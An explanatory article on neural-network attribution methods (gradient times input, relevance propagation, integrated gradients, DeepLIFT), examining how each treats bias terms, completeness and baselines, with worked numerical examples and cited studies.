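# Completeness, baselines and bias terms in neural network attribution

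## What attribution maps are, and where a network's constant terms come in

An attribution method takes one output of a neural network and divides it among the features of the input. A feature is a single number that goes into the network, such as the brightness of one pixel or a patient's blood pressure. Each feature gets a score, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For images, researchers usually arrange the scores in the shape of the picture and colour them. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common convention of using red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. The coloured picture is called an attribution map or saliency map, though "saliency map" can also mean a map that shows only the size of each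 score, without its sign.

People use attribution maps to find out what a prediction was based on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, the sort of fault a map can expose. But a network also adds constants that don't come from any pixel. Part of nearly every output comes from these constants, and attribution methods differ in how they handle that part.

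### Features, scores and slopes

Here, a network is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number. A classifier returns one number per class, but a map explains one class at a time. The number explained is usually the logit, the raw score of the class before the softmax converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, defines f in this way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives an early reason for preferring the raw score when generating images that maximise a class, which is that the probability of a class can be raised merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. The same concern applies to attribution, because a map of the probability of "dog" would partly reflect the score for "cat".

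The gradient of f at x is a list of d slopes. The i-th slope is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed.

The network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products, adds a learned constant (the bias term) and passes the total z through an activation function. In much of the attribution literature, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes z along unchanged when it is positive (the unit is "on") and outputs zero when it is negative (the unit is "off"). The bias term therefore sets the threshold for turning the unit on. For example, a unit with a bias term of −2 stays off until the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds 2.

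### The linear case

Without the activation function, nothing remains but a linear model:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input. The natural measure of feature i's contribution to the output is wᵢxᵢ, and these products sum to f(x) − b. Suppose a model prices a flat at 50,000 plus 3,000 per square metre. A flat of 80 square metres is then priced at 290,000, of which 240,000 comes from its size and 50,000 is the constant term b, which is the same for every flat.

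Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, make the same point by counting parameters. A linear model of D features has D + 1 parameters, but a map has only D entries. This does little harm in a linear model, because the constant term b is the same for every input and can be reported once beside the scores.

### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

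A network with ReLU units turns out to be a linear model too, but a different one in different parts of the input space. The derivation is short for one hidden layer. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and bias terms of that layer, and w₂ and b₂ those of the output. For a given input, write D for the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by D does exactly what the ReLU does at that input, so

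f(x) = w₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (w₂DW₁)x + (w₂Db₁ + b₂)

As long as the same units stay on, D does not change, and f is a linear model with effective weights w₂DW₁ and effective bias w₂Db₁ + b₂. The effective weights are the gradient.

Deeper networks need only the same substitution again, layer after layer. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, carry it through for any depth, and Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, writes the effective bias of a network with L layers of weights as

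b(x) = b_L + Σ W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D_ℓ b_ℓ, with the sum over the layers ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

Each bias term contributes to the output through every path of units that are on, multiplied by the weights along that path. The contribution from an early layer's bias term can therefore be larger or smaller than the term itself, or have the opposite sign. A bias term whose unit is off contributes nothing.

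The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. One linear model (with its constant) holds throughout each region, which is why the network is called "piecewise linear". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points out that convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear too, since their layers are also linear maps. The slopes can be undefined only on the borders between regions, where some unit is exactly at its threshold.

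Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. The network divides the square in which both inputs range from −1 to 1 into 22 regions. In one quarter of the square, both units of the first layer are off. Each of the four units in the next layer then receives only its own bias term, −0.3, so all four are off too, and the output is just the last layer's bias term. Neither input feature affects the output there, so an attribution map has no feature to assign it to.

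So the effective b depends on x, although it is constant within a region. As Srinivas and Fleuret put it, a network's bias terms "cannot be collapsed to a constant scalar term", unlike the b of a linear model. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) directly tested how much this matters in practice. They trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, split the scores for each test image into w·x and b, and classified the image using only one of the two parts.

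| Test accuracy (%) | Whole score | w·x only | b only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| FMNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 |

If b were the same for every image, a classifier that used b alone would always predict the same class, and would be right for one image in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in a hundred on CIFAR-100. The actual figures are far higher, so b is not a harmless offset. It must carry information about the image, and it can only do so through the pattern of units that are on. The clothing result is much weaker, though still above one in ten. These percentages are not shares of credit, because training fitted the two halves to work together and the test runs each by itself. For CIFAR-10, the two percentages add up to well over 100.

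The size of the problem also varies with the architecture. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares image classifiers with different normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and can add constants called implicit bias terms. With batch or instance normalisation, bias terms made up most of the gap between the top two predictions. With layer normalisation they were not decisive, and with position normalisation they seemed to favour the runner-up.

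### Completeness

Many attribution methods aim at a property called completeness: the scores add up to the quantity that the method sets out to explain. There are two versions of it. Writing φᵢ for the score of feature i, the scores may sum to the output,

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x)

or they may sum to a difference between two outputs,

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where x′ is a baseline, a reference input against which the method explains the prediction. An all-black image is a common choice. The property has collected several names from the traditions that arrived at it separately. It is "efficiency" in cooperative game theory, "local accuracy" in the work on SHAP and "summation-to-delta" in the work on DeepLIFT, while "conservation" belongs to relevance propagation and goes with the sum to f(x).

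Reviews often give the two equations side by side, joined by an "or", as Wang, Zhang and colleagues do, but the choice between them matters for bias terms. If a network ignores its input and always returns b, no feature has any effect, so by a condition that most of the literature accepts, every feature should score zero. The scores then sum to zero, which agrees with f(x) − f(x′), since that is b − b, but contradicts f(x) unless b is zero. A method whose scores must sum to f(x) therefore has to assign constants to features that did not contribute to them, or work only on networks without constants.

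In a linear model, subtracting the output at a baseline x′ cancels b and leaves w·(x − x′). In a ReLU network, the bias is only guaranteed to cancel when x and x′ lie in the same linear region. Otherwise, the difference in outputs includes the difference between two effective biases, b(x) − b(x′), and the method has to distribute any remainder over the features.

Attribution methods mostly agree when f is linear and has no constant term. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for such a function, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity must return the products wᵢxᵢ. For other functions, completeness alone does little to determine the attributions, because it is one equation in d unknowns and has infinitely many solutions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the ones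 they made.

In the original papers, "completeness" does not always refer to a sum. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map complete if some function, not necessarily addition, recovers the output from the map and the input. Armenta warns that the term has two incompatible senses and distinguishes the claim that the scores add up to the logit from the stronger claim that they determine the whole linear model around x.

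### What would change the output, and what made it up

A map can answer either of two questions, and Ancona and colleagues separate them with an example about money. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The next dollar should go into the second investment, because its slope is 10 and the first's is 1.05. But suppose someone has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The capital comes to 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, which is a slip, since the total is 115,000.) The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, even though the second ranks higher by slope, and both rankings are correct.

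An attribution map can measure sensitivity, which is how much the score responds to a small change in an input, or contribution, which is how much of the total score the input accounts for. The early saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues measure sensitivity. They display the size of the score's slope with respect to each pixel, and so mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", which can be confusing because Sarpong and Commey apply "local" to any explanation of a single prediction, whether it measures sensitivity or contribution. According to Srinivas and Fleuret, the two almost always identify entirely different features in practical networks.

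A constant changes the total but not the slopes. A gift of 5,000 dollars, payable at the end of the ten years whatever happens, doesn't change the advice about the next dollar. But it raises the total to 120,000 dollars, and the two investments account for only 115,000 of that. Similarly, a map of slopes can leave out bias terms within a region, but a map meant to show what an output consists of has to assign them somewhere.

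### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two features, one hidden unit and two bias terms, and it is enough to show how the methods differ:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1, at the input x = (3, 1)

The hidden unit receives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so it is on, and the output is f = 3 + 1 = 4. The gradient at this input is (1, 2).

The line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 splits the plane into two regions. In the region containing the input (3, 1), f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, so the effective bias b is −1, the sum of the two bias terms. In the other region, the unit is off, the gradient is (0, 0) and f is 1 everywhere, so b is 1. The effective bias can therefore change sign between regions even with a single unit.

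Even here, people can disagree about what the scores should add up to. The weighted features w·x sum to 5, but the output is 4. The origin (0, 0) lies in the other region, where the output is 1, so a method that uses the origin as its baseline divides up the difference, 4 − 1 = 3.

Researchers have dealt with the constant in five ways. Gradient times input, and the relevance propagation rule that matches it on ReLU networks, leave the bias terms out of the scores. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a single baseline and divide the difference in output among the input features. SHAP and expected gradients average this comparison over a set of reference inputs, called a background dataset, so the scores are relative to the average output. Full gradients give the bias terms their own scores alongside those of the features. Some researchers build the network without bias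 terms, so there is no such constant to assign.

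## Gradient times input and relevance propagation, which leave bias terms out

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear score w·x + b, in which b doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels. A deep network isn't linear, so near the given image they replaced it with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function with the same value and slopes at that image. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the pixels. Their early saliency maps show only the size of each pixel's slope, or the largest size among the three slopes (red, green and blue) of a colour pixel.

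These maps could locate objects even though the network had not been trained to do so, but they were not especially accurate. In the 2013 localisation challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a procedure built on them had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

### Multiplying the slope by the input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied each slope by the value of its feature:

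φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

One reason given for using gradient times input was that it improved the attribution maps. Ancona and colleagues are wary of this reason, since a map multiplied by a sharp photograph may look sharp only because the photograph is.

The other reason has more substance. If f kept its present slopes all the way from x down to the origin, then setting every input to zero would lower the output by exactly the sum of the scores:

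f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_d·∂f/∂x_d

The user doesn't choose a baseline because the formula has one built in, the input in which every feature is zero. A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, however steep its slope. But a value of zero doesn't always mean that nothing is there. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of handwritten digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so zero was a mid-grey in their experiments.

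In the small example network, multiplying the gradient (1, 2) by the input (3, 1) gives the scores (3, 2). They sum to 5, but the output is 4. The difference, −1, is the effective bias. In every ReLU network, the scores sum to f(x) − b(x), where b(x) is the effective bias, so the attribution map omits b(x).

The scores' sum of 5 is also wrong as an estimate of how much the output drops when both features are set to zero. The output drops by only 3, from 4 to 1, because the hidden unit turns off on the way and the output then stops falling. Each score is exactly right for its own feature, since setting x₁ alone to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ alone to zero lowers it by 2. No pair of scores could match all three drops, because 3 and 2 don't sum to 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, the scores cannot match the effect of removing features both singly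 and in groups unless the network behaves linearly.

### Relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) argued that the slope of f at x has no direct relationship to the value f(x), so it cannot explain how that value came about. Their method, LRP, instead divides up the value itself by passing it back through the network one layer at a time.

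The output unit starts with a relevance equal to f(x). Each unit j then passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its total:

R(i ← j) = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Each unit in the lower layer sums the relevance it receives from the units above and passes it down, until the relevance reaches the input features. The guiding principle is conservation, which says that the relevance in every layer should sum to f(x). In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electric charge, by which the charge flowing into a junction must equal the charge flowing out.

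Dividing by zⱼ can make the shares enormous when zⱼ is close to zero. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small constant ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. The constant also absorbs some relevance, especially where the contributions to a unit are weak or cancel out. Arras and colleagues note that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient parts of an explanation.

In this example, ε is small enough to neglect. The output unit's total is 4, with 3 from the hidden unit and 1 from its own bias term. Its relevance is also 4, so the hidden unit receives 3 and the bias term receives 1. The hidden unit's total is 3, with 3 from x₁, 2 from x₂ and −2 from its bias term. Its relevance is also 3, so x₁ receives 3, x₂ receives 2 and the bias term receives −2.

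The inputs again receive (3, 2). Relevance is conserved only if the bias terms also count as recipients, since 3 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 4. In Bach and colleagues' general formula, a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of each unit's relevance goes to its bias term, which "absorbs" relevance if the fraction is positive and "injects" it if the fraction is negative. Arras and colleagues picture the bias term as an extra unit whose activation is always 1. This unit has no inputs, so any relevance it receives stays there.

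### Why the two methods give the same scores

Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient times input and relevance propagation agree for all networks with piecewise linear activations, provided that the denominator in relevance propagation includes the bias terms. Ancona and colleagues later gave a proof that also covers other activation functions, starting at the output and working back through the network.

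Suppose that the relevance of unit j equals its activation aⱼ times sⱼ, the slope of f with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f(x) and the slope is 1. By the LRP rule, unit j then passes to unit i in the layer below

(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼsⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · sⱼ

The chain rule gives the same product for the slope, except that it has the slope of the activation function at zⱼ where LRP has the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ. For a ReLU these are equal, because both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The relevance of unit i is therefore its activation times its slope, and the argument repeats down to the inputs, where it yields gradient times input. So in a ReLU network, the simplest form of LRP is built from the slopes that Bach and colleagues had rejected.

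With other activation functions, the two methods give different attributions. Tanh returns 0 at zero, so the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is its average slope between 0 and zⱼ, which is a sensible quantity. The sigmoid function returns 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as zⱼ approaches zero. At zⱼ = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that on digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus units, the epsilon rule concentrated the attribution on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps.

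The equality also requires a negligible ε, though a larger one can be useful in practice. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) describes training classifiers to ignore image backgrounds by optimising their explanations. Training converged better, and the classifiers were less influenced by the background, with LRP and a nonzero ε than with ε = 0, gradient times input or plain gradients. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) instead redefines the contributions so that the method never divides by a value near zero and needs no ε.

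### Variants that handle the bias share differently

In some versions of LRP, the bias terms keep no share of the relevance. Bach and colleagues' first, simplified formula leaves bⱼ out of the denominator, so a unit passes all its relevance to its inputs. They also allow the bias term's share to be redistributed to the inputs afterwards, and for a linear model they split b equally among the features. Their alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β, which sum to 1. Many users set α = 1 and β = 0, which keeps only the positive contributions. These choices give four different results on the example network.

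| Treatment of the bias terms | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator, keeping their share (epsilon rule) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Left out of the denominator | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Share split equally among the unit's inputs | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The attributions in the second and third rows add up to the output of 4, but only because they include constants that the features didn't supply. In the last row, the hidden unit's bias term drops out because it is negative, while the output's positive bias term still absorbs a relevance of 1. With a single hidden unit, x₁ ranks first in every row. In a larger network, where each unit has its own bias term, the order of the features can also change.

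Two software packages can give different relevances under the same rule. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares innsight and innvestigate on a network with one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias term of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, innsight gives the input a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate gives it 1. The likely cause is that innvestigate includes the bias term in the positive part even though it is negative.

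The surest way to get exact conservation is to have no bias terms. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) lists training with the biases fixed at zero as one way to do this, and adds that the propagation rule must not leak relevance either, which rules out the epsilon rule.

The epsilon rule leaves bias terms out of the attribution map. Like gradient times input, it also assigns nothing to a feature whose value is zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) treats this as a distortion and points to special input-layer rules that avoid it.

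### The case for leaving bias terms out

A bias term has the same value for every image, so it is not evidence that this image shows a dog. It also has no natural location on a map drawn over the image. On this view, the gap between 5 and 4 in the example is not a defect, because the map shows only the features' contribution of 5 and leaves out the constants' contribution of −1.

The method is also fast. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) timed several methods on artificial data tables with 20 features. Gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds per dataset, integrated gradients about 2 seconds and SHAP about 33. Gradient times input also doesn't require choosing a baseline, a point Bach and colleagues emphasize for LRP. Zero is still an implicit baseline, but Ancona and colleagues consider it reasonable, if arbitrary, because the output for an all-zero input is often near zero even in networks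 with bias terms.

Katakam's data came from known formulas, so the correct scores were known. On a linear task, the rank correlation between the correct scores and gradient times input was 0.52, the lowest of the five methods tested, against 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.64 for SHAP. On two nonlinear tasks it scored 0.40 and 0.43, practically tied with integrated gradients, while SHAP scored 0.51 and 0.47. But for the nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed the "correct" scores by multiplying each feature by its slope in the true formula. Those tasks can therefore test how well a method recovers gradient times input from a trained network, but not whether gradient times input is the right measure. On two real datasets, about income and credit card default, the five methods were nearly tied.

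The argument for leaving bias terms out is weakest where it infers that their contribution is constant because the terms themselves are constant. In an experiment by Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, the effective bias classified images by itself, which is evidence against that inference.

### Removing the bias terms from more than 20 classifiers

How much a map loses by ignoring bias terms is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) set the bias terms of more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers to zero, without retraining. Most stopped working, but six kept nearly all their accuracy: AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1. These were the only networks without batch normalisation, which adds its own constants. Five of the six lost less than 1% in accuracy, though the main text names CaffeNet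 as the exception and the supplement names one of the InceptionV1 networks. In all six, removing the bias terms had nearly the same effect as multiplying every class score by one factor below 1, which makes the network less confident but keeps the classes in the same order.

Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the bias terms of two networks to zero while retraining each network to reproduce its original outputs. VGG-16 recovered all of its accuracy, and ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, recovered more than 99%. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that the role of bias terms in modern image classifiers is "mostly superficial".

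That conclusion about what a network needs does not necessarily describe what a given network does. The retrained ResNet-50 has different weights from the original, which fails without its bias terms. The study's own figures show how much those terms matter in the original. For a picture of a gazelle, the original gave a class score of 18.3, yet in many layers the products of activation and slope had a negative sum. In the retrained network, these products summed to the class score of 20.2 in every layer, as they must without bias terms.

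Grabska-Barwińska then tested whether maps improve once their values add up correctly. The ablation test removes pixels from an image, starting with those the map ranks lowest, until the predicted class changes. A better map lets more pixels be removed. The test then subtracts the amount that can be removed when the ranking comes from a different image's map, to correct for the damage that any similar pattern of holes would do. Removing the bias terms improved signed maps from most of the middle layers of ResNet-50, but not the best maps, which came from the top two layers and ignored signs. Grabska-Barwińska therefore judged that completeness "is not essential for interpretability".

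The paper proposes building maps from hidden activations. In a given layer, the method multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation, adds up the products at each position and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In VGG-16, these maps beat maps made from the bias terms in every layer. Combining the maps from the top three layers was enough to beat a version of the full-gradient map, which adds the bias terms' contributions to those of the pixels.

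In VGG-16, gradient times input on the pixels did worse than the plain gradient, and adding it to the hidden-layer maps made them worse. The study therefore supports leaving out bias terms, but gives little support to gradient times input, the best-known method that leaves them out.

Maps of hidden activations don't fully leave bias terms out either. In the example network, the hidden unit's activation times its slope is 3, because the features contribute 5 and the unit's bias term contributes -2. An activation includes the effect of every bias term at or below its layer, so the map omits only those above. Such maps may succeed because bias terms are harmless to ignore or because including most of them helps, and we cannot tell which from the experiment.

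### Saturation

The most serious objection to gradient times input is that a unit that is off has a slope of zero, even though its being off can be the reason for the output. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs. When both inputs are 0, a ReLU unit inside the network has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5. When both are −1, the unit is off and the output is 0.1. Changing the inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.4, but both slopes are zero at (−1, −1), so gradient times input and the epsilon rule both give each input a score of zero. This is called saturation, meaning that a feature has had its full effect and changing it slightly makes no further difference.

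Saturation is closely related to the treatment of bias terms. At (−1, −1) the slopes contribute nothing, so the whole output of 0.1 is the effective bias, b(x). Because the method leaves out b(x), it discards the effect of features turning units off as well as the constants.

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the methods on a network trained to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, gradient times input misses GATA altogether, while their own method, DeepLIFT, gives both patterns large scores. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one sequence. The network also used a variant of the ReLU with a learned slope below the threshold, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of units that are off.

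Some saturation is easy to avoid. A sigmoid or softmax at the end of a network flattens out for confident predictions, so Shrikumar and colleagues explained the raw score instead. LRP also avoids part of the problem in networks with tanh units, because it uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input rather than the slope. At zⱼ = 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002, but the ratio is 0.2. For a ReLU that is off, the slope and the ratio are both zero.

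At (−1, −1), zero is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because no small change to either input would alter the output. But gradient times input is meant to measure contribution, and the inputs did contribute in the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, where they brought the output down from 0.5 to 0.1. A network that returned 0.1 for every input would have the same value and slopes at (−1, −1), although its inputs would contribute nothing. No method that uses only the value and slopes at the input can tell the two networks apart.

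## Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare with one reference input

Integrated gradients can distinguish a saturated network from a constant one because they accumulate the gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the input x. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores at (−1, −1) in Shrikumar and colleagues' saturated network sum to −0.4, while those in a constant network are all zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule that economists use to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

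### From the chain rule to the scores

The method moves every feature from its baseline value to its actual value at a steady rate. A number α runs from 0 to 1 and marks the progress, so the current point is

x′ + α(x − x′)

Along this line, f depends on α alone. Feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule f changes at the rate

(x₁ − x′₁)·∂f/∂x₁ + … + (x_d − x′_d)·∂f/∂x_d

with the slopes taken at the current point. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′). The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so each feature has its own term:

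φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These terms are the scores, so completeness follows directly. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature i along the path. The factor in front is the feature's change from its baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline scores zero.

In a ReLU network, the slopes jump where the path crosses from one linear region into another. The average slope is the sum of each region's weights multiplied by the fraction of the path in that region.

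### The worked example

For the earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1, with the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (3α, α), and the hidden unit receives 3α + 2α − 2 = 5α − 2. The unit is off until α = 0.4 and on for the remaining 60% of the path. The slopes are (0, 0) while it is off and (1, 2) while it is on, so they average (0.6, 1.2). Multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives the scores (1.8, 1.2). They sum to 3, which is the output of 4 minus the baseline's output of 1.

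Only the hidden bias term can affect the scores. The final one, +1, adds the same amount at both ends of the path and doesn't change any slope, so the scores would be the same if it were 100. The hidden one sets the point at which the unit switches on. If it were −4 instead of −2, the unit would switch on at 80% of the path and the scores would shrink to (0.6, 0.4). With any hidden bias term of zero or more, the unit would be on throughout and the scores would be (3, 2).

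Integrated gradients give (1.8, 1.2), while gradient times input gives (3, 2). They differ because the effective bias changes by −2 between the baseline and the input, and integrated gradients divide that change between the features, assigning −1.2 to x₁ and −0.8 to x₂.

With one hidden unit, the bias term scales both scores by the same factor. Integrated gradients assign nothing to bias terms, but with more units a bias term can change which feature scores higher. In ReLU(x₁ − 2) + ReLU(2x₂), at the same input and baseline, the first unit is active for only the last third of the path, so the scores are (1, 2). Without the −2, they would be (3, 2).

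### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to show which attribution method was best. With every test they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from a badly behaved network, a bad attribution method or the unnatural altered inputs used for testing. They therefore wrote down axioms, properties that an acceptable method should have.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients can fail this requirement when the function saturates. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope at the input is zero, so the plain gradient gives x a score of zero. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second,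 so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, however they are built. Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that can be swapped without changing the function, provided they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

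Integrated gradients satisfy all of these, but so do other methods. Integrating the slopes along any other route from x′ to x also gives scores with the right sum. In the worked example, moving x₁ first raises the hidden unit's total from −2 to 1, which adds 1 to the output. Moving x₂ then adds 2, so the scores are (1, 2). If x₂ moves first, the total only reaches the threshold of 0 and the output doesn't change. Moving x₁ then adds 3, so the scores are (3, 0).

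### What it takes to make the straight line unique

The 2017 paper justified the straight line with two claims, both of which turned out to be false. The first, for which it cited a theorem on cost sharing by Eric Friedman, was that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

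In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the first error to the difference between costs and networks. In Friedman's setting, a cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, and this also allows paths that double back. Suppose f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1). A path can raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, then bring x₁ back to 0.5. The scores are −0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They sum correctly to 0.5, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

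An additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, rules this out. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the remaining methods are those that integrate along a path that never doubles back, or average over several such paths.

The symmetry argument has a different gap, which Lerma and Lucas found in 2021. The axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a method can still satisfy it while using a path that isn't straight in all other cases.

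In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) closed these gaps with several sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. One set consists of linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Affine scale invariance requires that the scores not depend on a feature's units, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, their scores relative to a zero baseline are proportional to their values.

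These conditions give the answer in the worked example without any integral. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, its value is 2 instead of 1, and the function becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 1, which depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The scores are then in the ratio 3 to 2 by proportionality and sum to 3 by completeness, so they must be 1.8 and 1.2.

That argument depends mostly on proportionality, which is natural for investors who put the same kind of money into one fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for the features of a network. Another of their results starts from products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. If the baseline is zero and both features equal 2, integrated gradients give x₁ 100/101 of the output because x₁ is 100 of the 101 factors. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching features from the baseline to the input, gives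 each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients division fairer, but they doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

The same disagreement appears for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path, while the Shapley value splits the output equally between them. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

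Giving the full score to one feature also makes the scores unstable. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, x₁ gets the full score at (1, 0.99) and x₂ gets it at (0.99, 1). At (1, 1), integrated gradients is undefined because the whole path runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where the slopes don't exist.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT makes a similar comparison without a path. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records each unit's total in both runs, z̄ and z. Its rescale rule then works backwards from the output, as ordinary backpropagation does, but replaces the slope of each activation function a with the ratio

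(a(z) − a(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

The score is the result multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Ancona and colleagues proved that this form is equivalent to the original rule, which passes activation differences down the layers much as relevance propagation passes relevance.

In the worked example, the hidden unit's total is −2 at the baseline and 3 at the input, and its activation rises from 0 to 3. The ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, so the scores are 3 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the same as for integrated gradients. The two methods agree because the unit's total rises at a steady rate along the straight path, which makes the ratio equal to the average slope. In deeper layers the totals no longer rise steadily, so the methods can differ. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially for simple networks. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, while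 integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

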